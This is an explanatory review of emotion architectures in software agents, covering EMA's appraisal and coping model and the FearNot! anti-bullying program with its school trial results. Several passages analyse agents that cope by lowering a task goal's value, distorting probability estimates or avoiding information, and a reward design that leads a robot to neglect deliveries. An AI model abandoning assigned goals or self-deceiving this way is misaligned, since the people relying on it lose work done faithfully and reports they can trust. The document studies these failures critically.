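# What Emotion Architectures in Software Agents Achieved for Behavior

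## What an emotion architecture is, and how its effect can be tested

An emotion architecture is a design for a software agent or robot in which one component, the emotion module, computes a state such as fear, guilt or hope and passes it to other parts of the agent. The state can then influence what the agent learns, how it plans, what it does next or what expression it shows. Researchers have worked on such designs since the 1980s and have used them in characters for interactive stories, mobile robots, simulated people for training, and groups of agents that play cooperation games. The work draws on psychology as much as on computer science, and much of it is called affective computing.

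In this literature, "emotion" is a label for something a program computes. Fear may be a single number that rises when a robot hits a wall, or one entry in a list of twenty-two emotions. Using the label doesn't settle whether a machine could feel anything. Andrew Ortony, a psychologist who helped write a theory that many of these programs use, counts a mental state as an emotion only if its owner consciously experiences it (*The Challenge of "Defining" Emotions*, 2025), and a number in a program is no evidence of that. But anyone can observe what a program does. The outcomes that matter most here are whether agents with emotion modules treated others better and whether they kept to their goals under pressure.

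### Why engineers wanted emotions in machines

The oldest argument comes from a 1967 essay about people, *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, by Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence. The essay answered a complaint from the psychologist Ulric Neisser that programs meant to simulate human thought had no emotions and pursued one goal, while people serve many motives at once. Simon started from the assumption that the mind does roughly one thing at a time under a hierarchy of goals. For example, a person walks to a certain block by repeatedly walking one block, crossing the street and checking the number, and walks each block by repeatedly stepping with the left foot and then the right.

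Such a system can handle several goals without emotion. It can queue them, give each a fixed share of time, or combine them into one set of criteria, as a chess program does when it protects its own pieces while attacking. It also needs rules for stopping, and Simon listed four: the goal is reached, the result is good enough, time has run out, or every known method has failed. Simon called the last two "impatience" and "discouragement", but a program can implement them with just a clock and a checklist of methods.

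The queue fails when goals have deadlines. A new goal waits until the current one ends, so an animal that finishes its meal before responding to an approaching predator will be killed. Simon concluded that the system needs an interrupt mechanism. A process must watch for urgent conditions more or less continuously while the main work goes on, and it must be able to interrupt that work, which is then either resumed later or abandoned. Urgent needs come from sudden external events, bodily stores that are running low, and memories that cause alarm. Simon proposed that this mechanism has the properties people usually ascribe to emotion.

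Two details of Simon's essay matter for what engineers built later. First, practice reduces the need for interruption. A learner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, while a skilled rider has one program for both talking and balancing. Second, an alarm that persists can interrupt the response it triggered, so that behavior becomes disorganized. An interrupt can therefore free an agent from a rigid plan but also keep it from finishing any plan. Simon's own example of a working interrupt, which did not require fear, was EPAM, a program that simulated rote learning and stopped studying one syllable when the next appeared.

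Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, applied the idea to machines. On their account, an emotion involves a disturbance in which the fulfilment or violation of one motive, real or imagined, upsets processes that other motives have started. Sloman (2004), in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, rejects the common reading that the 1981 paper says intelligence requires emotion. He argues that a robot with limited computing power in a fast-changing world needs quick, crude alarms that can override slower reasoning, and that these alarms make emotional disturbances possible. The disturbances are a side effect of useful machinery and can get in the way of sensible decisions. If Sloman is right, engineers should build a good alarm, and adding a component labelled "fear", as most of the people in this history did, may contribute nothing.

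They often cited the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who in 1994 proposed the somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that bodily sensations mark an event, or the thought of one, as good or harmful, and that these marks guide choice. His evidence came from patients whose brain damage had impaired their emotional processing and who then failed at work and in social life. In *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, a survey of 52 papers, Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017) write that such observations helped spark computer scientists' interest. But these patients are weak evidence that intelligence needs emotion, because, as Sloman points out, two capacities can depend on a common mechanism without either depending on the other. For example, a blown fuse can cut power to both the lights and the refrigerator, even though the refrigerator doesn't need the lights to work.

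There was also a social argument for giving agents emotions. Marsella, Gratch and Petta, in *Computational Models of Emotion*, trace it to the economist Robert Frank, who suggested in 1988 that anger and guilt reduce conflict within groups and so explain why people cooperate in games where a selfish player would cheat. If that is true of people, an agent with a working equivalent of guilt might behave better toward others.

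The Oz project at Carnegie Mellon University, under Joseph Bates, aimed to create characters for interactive drama rather than agents that make better decisions. *Building Emotional Characters for Interactive Drama* explains that readers call unemotional characters in novels "flat", and that the same should apply to characters controlled by a computer. These characters succeed if an audience can suspend its disbelief, which it can do even when a character chooses badly. A 2005 post on the blog Grand Text Auto doubted that a faithful model of human emotion, once "applied" to a character, would make the character believable. Success at either aim, better decisions or believable characters, is therefore little evidence of success at the other.

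### From an event to an emotion

Most of the programs rest on appraisal theory, the view in psychology that emotions arise from judgments about what an event means for one's goals and beliefs. Ortony illustrates it with the 2022 World Cup final, in which Argentina beat France. The same result brought the Argentine players joy and the French players disappointment because they had wanted opposite things.

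The version that programmers copied most is the OCC model, which Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins published in 1988 and which is named after their initials. It defines 22 emotion types by the judgments that produce them. *AppraisalCloudPCT*, a paper on a robot for autism therapy, summarizes the three kinds of judgment: a person judges events as desirable or undesirable, actions as praiseworthy or blameworthy, and objects or other people as likable or not. Joy and fear come from events, pride and admiration from actions, and love and hate from objects. Some emotions combine two judgments, such as gratitude, which combines approval of what someone did with pleasure at the result. The model appeals to programmers because each definition is almost an if-then rule.

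Ortony's example of a person of modest means who has bet five hundred dollars illustrates the whole sequence. In the version used here, which adds a football match, the bet is on a team that is losing with ten minutes left.

1. The person wants to keep the money, and the score now threatens that. This relation between situation and goal is the raw material.
2. Appraisal turns the relation into a few values. The event affects the person's own interests, it is undesirable, it has not happened yet, and it is likely, say 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.
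3. A rule maps the values to an emotion. In the OCC model, displeasure at the prospect of an undesirable event is fear.
4. A formula sets the intensity. Many programs use undesirability and likelihood, so if the loss rates 0.9 for undesirability, multiplying gives 0.72.
5. The fear has consequences. The person may try to hedge the bet, which changes the situation, or decide that the money never mattered, which changes only the person's mind. Psychologists call both coping.
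6. The team scores twice and wins. The person appraises the new situation, in which the feared event did not come about, and the rule for that pattern yields relief.

The sequence would have stopped at the fourth step if the stake had been one dollar. Ortony holds that an appraisal becomes an emotion only above a threshold, and that the prospect of losing a dollar falls below it and remains only a thought.

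Each step involves a design decision. Marsella and colleagues note that some programs add likelihood to undesirability where others multiply them. Under a plain sum, an agent would compute considerable fear of a terrible event whose likelihood is zero. The second step raises the harder question of whether the program or its designer appraises events. A few programs work out from an agent's own plans and goals that an event is bad for it. The best known is EMA, a model for virtual humans. In other programs, a designer enters that judgment by hand. *GAMYGDALA* (Popescu, Broekens and van Someren, 2013) describes an emotion engine of the same name for computer games, which falls between the two. The game developer lists a character's goals and marks how each event affects them, and the engine computes the emotion, so when the character reacts fittingly, that is partly due to the developer's judgments.

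### The first systems

Clark Elliott's Affective Reasoner of 1992 was among the earliest programs to turn the OCC model into working rules. Hoey (2021), in *Lecture 6*, counts 26 emotions in it, four more than in the original list. In the same period, the Oz group built an agent architecture called Tok, with an emotion component called Em. Bates, Loyall and Reilly wrote in *Integrating Reactivity, Goals, and Emotion in a Broad Agent* that their worlds needed agents with many abilities, even if each ability might be shallow. Em recorded what caused each emotion, so a character could be angry at somebody in particular.

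In 1997 Rosalind Picard's book *Affective Computing* named the field. It covered both machines that recognize human emotion and machines with emotional mechanisms of their own. The same year, Lola Cañamero published simulated creatures with internal bodily needs, whose emotions served more to keep the body in working order than to reason about events. Juan Velásquez's Cathexis model gave six basic emotions to a pet robot named Yuppy and later served as a basis for Kismet, a robot head known for its facial expressions. By the end of the decade the field had two traditions, one based on appraisal rules and the other on bodily needs. Researchers soon combined the second with machine learning.

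### Reward and bodily needs

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. The agent finds itself in some situation, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and gradually learns which actions bring the most reward over time. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent keeps an estimate Q of how much reward each action in each situation will eventually bring, and corrects it after every step:

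new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next situation − old Q)

The part in parentheses is the surprise, the gap between what the agent expected and what it got. The learning rate α sets how far one surprise moves the estimate. The discount factor γ, at most 1, sets how much future reward counts relative to immediate reward. Another setting controls how often the agent tries an action other than the one it currently rates highest.

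Homeostatic variables represent an agent's bodily needs. They are internal quantities, such as energy or temperature, that the agent tries to keep near a set point. Moerland and colleagues describe the usual calculation. The distance between a variable and its set point is a drive, the weighted sum of all drives is the agent's total need, and any fall in total need counts as reward. If a robot's energy has a set point of 10 and has dropped to 4, the drive is 6. Charging to 9 reduces the drive to 1, so the robot receives a reward of 5. Plugging in with a full battery gives no reward. The robot can therefore switch between work and charging without a rule for when to switch. Some researchers call a fall in total need happiness and a rise unhappiness. Others use those names for good and bad surprises, which the agent already computes as part of the Q-learning formula.

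### Where an emotion can act

A computed emotion has no effect until another part of the agent reads it. It can act in four places, and the example of a delivery robot with a low battery and a rising fear value shows how they differ.

**Reward.** The designer subtracts the fear value from the reward for deliveries, and the robot learns over many runs to avoid running low on charge. This is the most lasting influence and the riskiest for the task, because the robot now maximizes the combined reward rather than deliveries alone. If the fear penalty for a distant delivery is larger than the delivery reward, the robot will learn to stay near its charger, since that maximizes the combined reward. An emotional term like this is a kind of intrinsic reward, which the agent computes internally in addition to, or instead of, the task's reward.

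**Action choice.** High fear makes the robot turn back to the charger immediately, whether or not it learns from the episode. Simon's interrupt is in this category, as are robots that switch to a different behavior when a frustration value gets too high. Moerland and colleagues separately list a design in which the emotion becomes part of the situation that the agent perceives, but this design still affects behavior through the choice of action. The social robot Maggie, for instance, learned a separate set of action values for when it was "afraid".

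An emotion architecture can use fear to change an agent's learning parameters. One system from 2012 set the discount factor to 1 minus fear, so a more frightened agent gave less weight to distant rewards. Another system tied fear to the learning rate. Psychologists have not agreed on how emotions should map to such parameters.

With **expression alone**, the robot shows a worried face and keeps driving. Marsella and colleagues use nearly the same example to distinguish emotions that address their own cause from emotions that do not. If a robot only looks afraid as its battery runs down, its expression does nothing to recharge the battery unless a person sees it and plugs the robot in.

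### What counts as better behavior, and as proof

Prosocial behavior is action by the agent itself that benefits others and causes the agent to lose or forgo something. For example, a robot behaves prosocially if it gives up its turn at the charger and loses an hour's work. Persuading a passer-by to help by showing a sad face doesn't count, because the passer-by makes the sacrifice. The agent's loss is best measured in the outcome of the task, because internal reward can hide it. If an agent's reward includes a guilt penalty, the agent may receive more reward every time it shares, even though it gives up something it could have kept.

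Goal stability means keeping to an assigned goal through setbacks, pressure and learning, but dropping it when there is good reason. A fair test therefore includes situations in which the agent ought to quit, since an agent that never gives up would score perfectly on persistence alone. Emotion modules can make an agent more or less persistent. Computed hope may keep it trying after a first failure, while computed distress may lead it to drop the goal to relieve the distress. People are known to cope this way, but it is a poor trait in an assistant.

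One of the four questions to ask about every system in this history is whose behavior changed. Many studies with emotional characters measured the people who interacted with them and found that those people became more polite or more trusting. That result can be useful, but it isn't evidence that the character treated anyone better.

Testing an emotion module also requires a baseline. Unless a robot without the module has tried the same task with the same information and the same amount of practice, it is hard to tell whether the module helped. The usual method is ablation, which removes one component to see how the system performs without it. Comparison across research groups would help too, but Moerland and colleagues found no team that had reproduced another's emotional test scenario.

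How long an effect lasts is easy to overlook. An emotional reward may speed up learning in the first hundred trials but make no difference by the thousandth, once an agent without it has caught up. Simon's example of the cyclist suggests a similar pattern, since interruptions help the beginner but fade as the rider gains skill. People's reactions to an expressive robot may also wear off, which a single laboratory session cannot show.

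Ablation alone cannot answer the last question, whether a plain mechanism would have done the same. Without its fear module, the delivery robot may well run flat in a corridor, but that shows only that it needed something to watch its battery. To show that it needed fear, the experimenter has to build a third robot, with one line of code in place of the fear module that sends it to the charger when the battery falls below 20 percent, and the emotional robot has to outperform it. Many emotional mechanisms have a plain equivalent. Adding an emotional term to the reward is what engineers call reward shaping, and a bonus for novelty, which appraisal theorists would recognize, has long been a standard way to make learning programs explore. An emotion module may still be useful if one fear value can replace twenty separate thresholds, or if it copes with a danger that nobody wrote a rule for. The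 experimenter can test whether it performs better by giving all three robots a hazard that their designers did not foresee.

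## An appraisal and coping model in virtual humans: EMA

EMA is an emotion module that Jonathan Gratch and Stacy Marsella built at the University of Southern California for characters in a military training simulation. It is named after *Emotion and Adaptation*, a 1991 book by the psychologist Richard Lazarus, and follows his account of appraisal and coping. Most earlier programs used a computed emotion to pick an expression or an action. EMA also models how people cope inwardly when something upsets them, such as by deciding that a goal never mattered much. This makes it useful for studying what happens to an agent's goals when its designers copy human emotion closely.

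*A Domain-independent Framework for Modeling Emotion* (Gratch and Marsella, 2004) describes the simulation, called the Mission Rehearsal Exercise. The trainee commands a peacekeeping unit that has collided with a civilian vehicle, badly hurting a boy. Life-size characters on a screen thirty feet wide play a platoon sergeant, a medic and the boy's mother, and the trainee has to talk with them and decide what to do. The characters needed emotions because a leader must notice when subordinates are under stress and weigh their advice accordingly. An anecdote from a command school also motivated this. Trainees in no-win exercises there casually ordered simulated units to sacrifice themselves, without considering the effect on morale.

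### The record that EMA appraises

EMA appraises a stored record, called the causal interpretation, of past events, the current situation and possible futures. The record lists states that can be true or false, and actions with their preconditions and effects. Links show which actions bring about or threaten each state. Each uncertain outcome has a probability, and each state that matters has a utility between −100 and 100. The record also marks what the agent intends. "Belief" and "intention" here are names for entries in this record, which the character's planning, perception and speech software all read and update.

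Gratch and Marsella explain the record with a fictional cancer doctor, Dr. Tom, whose eleven-year-old patient Jimmy is dying in severe pain. Only a large dose of morphine can still control the pain, and the doctor expects it to hasten death. For Dr. Tom, hastening death has a utility of −100. The record also holds the doctor's estimate of Jimmy's view, in which an earlier death has a utility of only −20. Getting the mother's approval for morphine has no value in itself, but it inherits a utility of −50 from what would follow.

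EMA stores utilities and intentions separately, so it can represent a character that intends something it doesn't want, which a simple list of goals could not do. When the mother asks for the pain to end, the character agrees and commits to that goal. The planner finds only one way to reach it, so the character now intends to obtain an approval that it rates at −50. EMA computes hope that the plan will fail, which can lead the character to try to talk the mother out of it.

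### From the record to an emotion

For each consequence of an action that matters to someone, EMA computes a set of appraisal variables:

- **Relevance** is whether the utility is large enough to bother with. The threshold is 1 in the designers' applications.
- **Desirability** is whether the consequence is good or bad, and by how much.
- **Likelihood** is its probability.
- **Causal attribution** is who gets the credit or blame. In the 2004 version this is simply whoever performed the action, even under coercion.
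- **Controllability** is the best chance that some known action would reverse a bad outcome or protect a good one.
- **Changeability** is the chance that the outcome will change without the agent doing anything.

EMA repeats the calculation from the viewpoint of other people in the scene. A later version adds expectedness, so that it can compute surprise.

Rules based on a simplified OCC model then turn these values into an emotion. A desirable outcome gives hope while it is uncertain and joy once it is certain. An undesirable one gives fear and then distress. EMA adds anger if somebody is to blame for an undesirable outcome, and guilt if the agent itself has caused something that another person would find undesirable. The intensity of an emotion is utility multiplied by probability. For example, once Jimmy's mother approves the morphine, the probability that it will hasten death rises to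 90 percent. The intensity is then 100 × 0.9 = 90, both for fear and for anger at the mother, whom EMA holds responsible.

The same dose of morphine would also relieve the pain, and EMA appraises that effect separately. A standard decision-theoretic calculation would add the good and bad outcomes, get a total near zero, and rate the morphine about the same as an action with no important effects. EMA instead keeps both a strong hope and a strong fear, and attention determines which one shapes the character's behavior. Whenever the planner or the speech software uses an entry in the record, EMA retrieves the emotions attached to it and adds to each a mood value that sums all current emotions of the same type. The strongest result sets the facial expression and the coping response. An agent can therefore get relief by dropping an intention, because the planner no longer looks up the abandoned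 goal and the fear attached to it rarely comes up.

### Twelve ways of coping

Coping in EMA runs appraisal in reverse. An emotion results from probabilities, utilities, intentions and judgments of blame, so the agent can change the emotion by changing any of them. *EMA* (Marsella and Gratch, 2009) lists twelve coping strategies.

| Strategy | What EMA changes | When EMA prefers it |
|---|---|---|
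| Planning or acting | Adds an intention to improve the outcome | Control is medium or high |
| Seeking help | Adds an intention to get someone else to act | That action is likely to succeed |
| Making amends | Adds an intention to undo harm the agent caused | The repair is likely to succeed |
| Procrastination | Postpones an intention | Control is low or moderate, but things may change on their own |
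| Resignation | Drops the intention to reach a goal and leaves its utility alone | Control is low |
| Avoidance | Adds an intention to get away from a threat | The threat is uncontrollable |
| Wishful thinking | Lowers the probability of a bad outcome or raises that of a good one | Control is low |
| Shifting blame | Changes who is responsible | Control is low |
| Distancing | Lowers the utility of a threatened goal | Control is low |
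| Positive reinterpretation | Raises the utility of a good side effect | Control is low |
| Seeking information | Adds an intention to monitor a state | The state is uncertain and control is high |
| Suppressing information | Adds an intention not to monitor a state | Control is low, or no doubt remains |

Marsella and Gratch found it hard to program psychologists' distinction between problem-focused coping, which changes the situation, and emotion-focused coping, which changes only the person's mind. An agent's outlook improves as soon as it forms a plan, even if it never carries the plan out.

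In the training exercise, the sergeant's choice of strategy affects his speech and gestures. When he is shifting blame, he says "she rammed into us" instead of "there was an accident", and waves a dismissive hand at the other driver. Emotion also helps the characters interpret questions. If the trainee arrives and asks what happened, the sergeant talks about the crash because it is the most emotionally intense event, even though the trainee's arrival is more recent. Gratch and Marsella grant that other mechanisms could have similar effects and that simple decision theory could guide the planning. They argue that using one mechanism for many components makes those components simpler to design. They support this engineering argument with a working system, but don't compare it with a simpler one.

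The table also shows why computed guilt does not by itself make an agent treat others better. Guilt can lead to amends, but if the agent has little control over the outcome, EMA favors shifting the blame. Gratch and Marsella give the human example of a driver who feels guilty about an accident and may either try to put things right or decide that the other driver was at fault. The suffering of others also has a limited effect. In the Dr. Tom example, EMA computes distress of 100 from Jimmy's viewpoint, but this distress is not part of the doctor's own emotional state. The doctor acts on Jimmy's pain because the designers gave its relief a modest positive utility for him.

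### A threatened goal, in numbers

Suppose the delivery robot from the previous section runs EMA in a hospital and has to bring a parcel to a ward by noon. Arriving on time has a utility of 80 (all numbers here are illustrative). The elevator breaks down, and the chance of arriving on time falls to 0.4. Hope is then 80 × 0.4 = 32, and fear is 80 × 0.6 = 48. Fear is stronger, so the robot copes with the fear. It knows of a ramp that would get it there on time with a probability of 0.7, so control is high, and it forms an intention to take the ramp. Fear drops to 80 × 0.3 = 24. Fear has dropped because the parcel is more likely to arrive on time, so the emotion has so far done what an engineer would want.

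Then the robot finds the door to the ramp locked. The chance of arriving on time drops to 0.1, fear is 72, and the robot has no other action to try. With control this low, EMA turns to strategies such as distancing. If each round of distancing cuts the goal's utility by a quarter, the first round lowers utility from 80 to 60 and fear from 72 to 54. The second lowers utility to 45 and fear to about 40, while the parcel's chance of arriving on time stays at 0.1.

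Distancing later leads the robot to make a worse decision. At a quarter to twelve a technician repairs the elevator, and the robot could now make the delivery with a probability of 0.9, but it would miss a charging slot worth 50. With the original utility, the delivery is worth 80 × 0.9 = 72, so the robot should go. After two rounds of distancing, the delivery is worth about 40, so the robot stays and charges. If it has also been suppressing information, it may not find out that the elevator is working.

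Resignation would have been safer because, although the robot would have stopped looking for a route, the delivery would still rate 80, so news of the repair could start the robot planning again. Wishful thinking would have been worse in a different way. Raising the recorded chance of success from 0.1 to 0.4 would bring fear back down to 48 while the robot was still behind a locked door, and would make the planner less likely to call for help.

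### How EMA compares with people

By 2004, fifteen cadets had tried the Mission Rehearsal Exercise, and a majority rated the characters' behavior as quite natural. The ratings included no comparison with an early prototype that had no model of emotion, though it was an obvious baseline. In *Evaluating the modeling and use of emotion in virtual humans*, Gratch and Marsella (2004) objected that "believability" has no agreed meaning and set a more demanding test, comparing EMA's internal values with data on human coping.

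The data came from the Stress and Coping Process Questionnaire, which clinicians use to compare a person's reactions to stress with those of healthy adults. Respondents imagine episodes that unfold in three phases. In one episode, they cannot find a document they urgently need to prove their qualifications. A few days later it is still missing, and in the end they have to make do with a less satisfactory substitute. At each phase they report what they would feel, how much control they would have and what they would do.

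All the episodes follow one of two patterns, each with a good and a bad ending. In the aversive pattern, something bad has already happened but may be reversible, while in the loss pattern, something bad is approaching. Gratch and Marsella wrote both into EMA and gave the threatened state a utility of 100. In their aversive episode, a friend has left and the agent could join a club to find company again. Joining had a 66 percent chance of working in the first phase, 33 percent in the second, and either 0 or 100 percent at the end. In the loss episode, the chance of the loss went from 50 to 75 percent and then to 100 or 0. EMA proposed coping strategies at every phase, but the experimenters did not carry out the strategies' effects.

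EMA matched seven of the nine trends that the questionnaire predicts for healthy adults and partly matched the other two. It rated the aversive episodes as more controllable. As control fell, it moved from action to emotion-focused coping. As the outcome became clearer, it switched from proposing to monitor the situation to proposing to avoid news of it.

The two partial failures concerned sadness and control. People report more anger and less sadness in aversive episodes than in loss episodes. EMA also computed more anger in aversive episodes, but it computed more sadness too, because its rule produced distress whenever something bad had happened, whereas many psychologists link sadness to a lack of control. In the loss episodes, people's sense of control declines from phase to phase. EMA's was zero from the start because the experimenters had given the agent no action that could affect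 the loss.

That second failure points to a weakness in some of the successes too. EMA appraised the aversive episodes as more controllable because the experimenters had included a useful action only in those episodes. The shift to emotion-focused coping follows almost directly from EMA's preference rules, which tie those strategies to low control. The match shows that the program implements the psychological theory correctly and that the theory agrees with the questionnaire's norms. It is weaker evidence that EMA would predict what a particular person would do in a new situation. Gratch and Marsella warn that their freedom in encoding the episodes may have biased the results, and that an average may not describe any individual well.

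*Assessing the validity of appraisal-based models of emotion* (Gratch, Marsella, Wang and colleagues, 2009) reports a later experiment in which 107 people played the board game Battleship for money. The opponent, who worked for the experimenters, watched the player's board through a hidden camera and decided which shots would hit. Players reported their emotions and their chances of winning at the start, in the middle and at the end. The experimenters sorted the players into four groups by how much they wanted to win, then fitted several formulas to the group averages. Multiplying utility by probability, as EMA does, accounted for 93 percent of the variation in hope and 92 percent in fear, while adding the two accounted for 60 and 30 percent. Multiplication also fitted joy and sadness better, though by a smaller margin, and the best-fitting curves for those two emotions were further from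 a plain product.

In the same contest, losing players came to value winning less, and the effect was stronger among those who had cared most at the outset, as EMA predicts for the coping strategy of distancing. They also reported trying less hard, though this result was only marginally significant. There was no evidence of wishful thinking, since losing players who badly wanted to win were, if anything, slightly more pessimistic about their chances than the rest, while the winners overrated theirs. These findings rely on self-reports, but they are better evidence than responses to imagined episodes, and they suggest that people do use distancing and that a faithful model should include it.

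### What human coping does to a goal

A faithful model of human coping therefore includes ways to feel better by giving up a goal or distorting a belief. EMA showed this most clearly in a case where it matched the human data. In the second phase of the aversive episode, joining the club still had a one-in-three chance of restoring a state with the highest possible utility, and the encoded action had no drawbacks. An agent that maximized expected utility would have joined, because joining had a positive expected utility of 33. EMA instead proposed that the agent lower the goal's utility and avoid information about the situation. This counts as a success on the questionnaire, because healthy adults also turn to emotion-focused coping as they lose control, but it would be a failure of goal stability in an assistant with an assigned task.

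The Dr. Tom example shows that the change can also lead to action. Gratch and Marsella describe how the doctor might at first decide against morphine because its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. Positive reinterpretation then raises the utility of ending the pain until the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and the doctor gives the drug. This may well be the right decision, but Jimmy's condition has not changed. The decision changed because of a procedure for reducing the doctor's own negative emotion.

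An agent with little control over a situation often has good reason to stop trying. But EMA can respond to low control by changing what the agent values, and that change outlasts the situation that caused it. Gratch and Marsella write that an agent should not be free to wish away important goals or beliefs, so EMA makes changes in small steps and reverses them if events contradict them. They call this far from a complete solution. The safeguard is easier to apply to beliefs than to values. If the doctor decides that morphine will not hasten death, later events can prove him wrong, but it is hard to think of an observation that would show the robot now cares too little about its parcel.

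EMA's builders reply that they set out to model people. A sergeant who blames the other driver is a success in the Mission Rehearsal Exercise because the trainee is there to learn how subordinates behave under stress and how far to trust what they say. By that standard, EMA would be worse without wishful thinking.

Gratch and Marsella also wanted to learn from emotion how to build intelligent systems in general, an aim they call more speculative. They argue that distorted beliefs can lower people's stress, lengthen their lives and strengthen their relationships, and that people may look irrational only because models of rationality use too few inputs. They add that appraisal and coping could help any agent decide when to abandon a commitment, by picking out the strongest conflicts among its goals and comparing ways to resolve them. The health benefits do not carry over to software, which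 has no body for stress to harm. The social benefits might carry over to an agent that interacts with people, but neither the questionnaire nor the board game could show this, because the questionnaire test never let coping take effect and the players in the board game were human. Neither test had an agent running EMA perform a task both with and without its emotion-focused strategies.

Such a comparison would be easy to set up, because whoever configures EMA already limits how far wishful thinking can shift a probability and how far positive reinterpretation can raise a utility. Setting both limits to zero and turning off distancing would leave an agent that can still plan, ask for help, wait or resign itself, but whose estimates and values change only in response to evidence and instructions.

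## An anti-bullying program with emotional characters: FearNot!

FearNot! is a computer program for primary schools in which children watch animated pupils bully a classmate and then advise the victim. Its characters run on FAtiMA, an emotion architecture that Dias and Paiva described in *Feeling and Reasoning* (2005). As in EMA, a character can cope with fear by changing its own goals and estimates, an idea Dias and Paiva adapted from Carmen's Bright IDEAS, an earlier interactive drama by Marsella and others. The FearNot! researchers tested their program in classrooms and measured whether the children who used it suffered less bullying, while EMA's designers compared their model with data on how people cope.

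### How the virtual victim decides

The child plays the victim's invisible friend. After each episode, the victim appears on screen and the child types advice that may affect the next episode. Dias and Paiva thought a timid character who did whatever a child suggested would stop being believable, so in FAtiMA the victim may be too afraid to follow the advice.

FAtiMA appraises events in two layers. A fast, reactive layer matches each event against rules that the designer wrote for that character, and computes emotions such as distress or gloating. These emotions can trigger impulsive responses, such as crying when a victim is very sad. A slower, deliberative layer updates the character's plans and computes hope and fear from how much a goal matters and how likely the current plan is to achieve it. The planner then works on the goal with the strongest emotions. Dias and Paiva based this rule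 on Sloman's view that emotions redirect limited resources to urgent matters.

Much of a character's personality consists of numbers. For each of the 22 emotions in the OCC model, the designer sets a threshold and a rate of decay. An emotion counts only if it exceeds the threshold, and its starting intensity is the excess. It then fades according to the formula

intensity after time t = starting intensity × e^(−bt)

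where a larger b means faster fading. With b at 0.1 per second, for example, an emotion loses half its strength in about seven seconds. A peaceful character has a high threshold and a large b for anger, so it is rarely angry and never for long.

Dias and Paiva explain the effect on behavior with the first episode, in which a bully called Luke insults John, who is studying in the classroom. The insult activates John's goal of fighting back, but every plan for doing so risks Luke hitting him. John also has a standing wish not to get hurt, so FAtiMA compares his hope of success with his fear of injury. If, for illustration, fighting back has an importance of 4, staying unhurt has an importance of 8, and success and injury each have a probability of one half, multiplying gives a hope of 2 and a fear of 4. Subtracting John's thresholds, say 1 for hope and 0.5 for fear, leaves a hope of 1 and a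 fear of 3.5, so he drops the plan and does nothing. A braver character with a fear threshold of 3.5 would be left with a fear of 0.5 and would fight back.

Whenever a character gives up in this way, FAtiMA makes the abandoned goal slightly less important, to soften the distress of failing. This is a mild form of EMA's distancing. The child's advice can make the goal more important. If the child types a word such as "hit", "kick" or "punch", the program treats it as a suggestion to fight back, which John accepts because he has no memory of trying it before. If the goal's importance rises to 10, his hope becomes 4, which is more than his fear, and he confronts Luke the next time. If it rises only to 8, his hope is 3 and he still backs down.

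The version that schools used included such refusals. In *Virtual Learning Intervention to Reduce Bullying Victimization in Primary School*, Sapouna, Wolke and colleagues describe a victim who does not follow advice to stand up to the bully if he or she does not feel strong enough. When the victim did try a strategy, its chance of success depended on a 0-to-10 rating that the researchers had based on earlier studies of bullying. The emotion module could therefore affect whether the victim acted on the advice, but the lesson about which strategies work came largely from the researchers' ratings.

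Luke runs on the same architecture as John. He notices John's books, plans to push them to the floor and does so. This makes him gloat, the OCC emotion of pleasure at someone else's misfortune, and the gloating triggers a taunt. When he later pushes John over, he appraises John's fall as very desirable. An emotion module can therefore produce cruel behavior as easily as kind behavior, depending on the goals and rules the designer gives it.

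### The trial in schools

The trial involved 1,129 children, with an average age of almost nine, in 27 schools in the UK and Germany during the 2007–2008 school year. The researchers had planned to assign classes at random, but too few schools had computers that could run the software smoothly, so they gave the program to classes with suitable machines and put the others on a waiting list. The two groups had similar family backgrounds and rates of bullying at the start. Schools with newer computers may still have differed in ways that nobody measured.

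Children in the program used it individually in three weekly sessions of about 30 minutes, while the control classes followed their normal curriculum. All the children answered questions about bullying before the program and again one and four weeks after it ended. Children counted as victims if they reported more than four incidents in the past month, either of direct bullying, such as hitting and name-calling, or of relational bullying, such as spreading rumors and leaving someone out. The main question was how many of the initial victims were no longer victims at each follow-up.

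| Initial victims who had escaped | Program, one week | Controls, one week | Program, four weeks | Controls, four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries | 50.0% | 35.5% | 53.8% | 50.4% |
| UK | 52.5% | 27.3% | 49.1% | 43.4% |
| Germany | 46.8% | 48.9% | 59.6% | 61.7% |

At one week, 53 of 106 victims in the program had escaped, about 15 more than expected at the control group's rate. After adjustment for age and gender, they were 1.41 times as likely to escape as the controls, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.81, so the result was barely statistically significant. The whole effect came from the UK, while in Germany the controls escaped at a slightly higher rate than victims in the program.

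By four weeks there was no significant difference in either country, because the controls had caught up, not because the children in the program had relapsed as a group. Half of the controls had escaped bullying without any program. At best, FearNot! helped some British children escape a few weeks earlier. The one-week questionnaire asked about the past month, most of which fell within the program, so the early result mainly describes weeks when FearNot! was still in use. It also relies on reports from children who knew they were taking part.

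The pattern was similar among all British children, including those who had not been victims at the start. At one week, 20.5 percent of those in the program were victims, compared with 32.8 percent of controls, but at four weeks the figures were 23.3 and 25.4 percent. The researchers also checked whether the program had led more children to bully others and found that it had not. At one week, 10.8 percent of the program group and 11.8 percent of the controls admitted to bullying, and the rates barely changed afterwards.

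Sapouna and colleagues suggest that practice with the virtual victim taught children useful strategies and gave them confidence. They cite a dose-response relationship in which each additional session of giving advice was associated with 9 percent higher odds of escaping bullying. Neither the number of episodes a child watched nor the total time spent on the program was related to escape in this way. This fits the idea that active participation helped, but children chose how much to type, and those who wrote more advice may have been more confident or better readers to begin with. The relationship between advice and escape also disappeared when the researchers looked only at British victims, the one group in which the program had an effect.

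They offer several explanations for the difference between the countries. The British children were about a year older and more used to computers in class. Software crashes troubled teachers in both countries, but the German teachers had less experience and less technical support. Four of the ten German teachers rated the software poor or very poor, compared with one of thirteen in the UK. Across both countries, children used the software for an average of 52 minutes instead of the planned 90.

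### Bystanders who became defenders

Vannini, Enz and colleagues (2011), in *FearNot!*, used the same trial to study bystanders. If the program made children feel for the virtual victim, it might also lead them to defend real ones. Defending a victim counts as prosocial behavior because the defender risks becoming the next target. The researchers asked children to name classmates who told bullies to stop, which avoids some of the problems of self-report. Among the 770 children who were not bullies, victims or defenders at the start, they counted how many their classmates later named as defenders.

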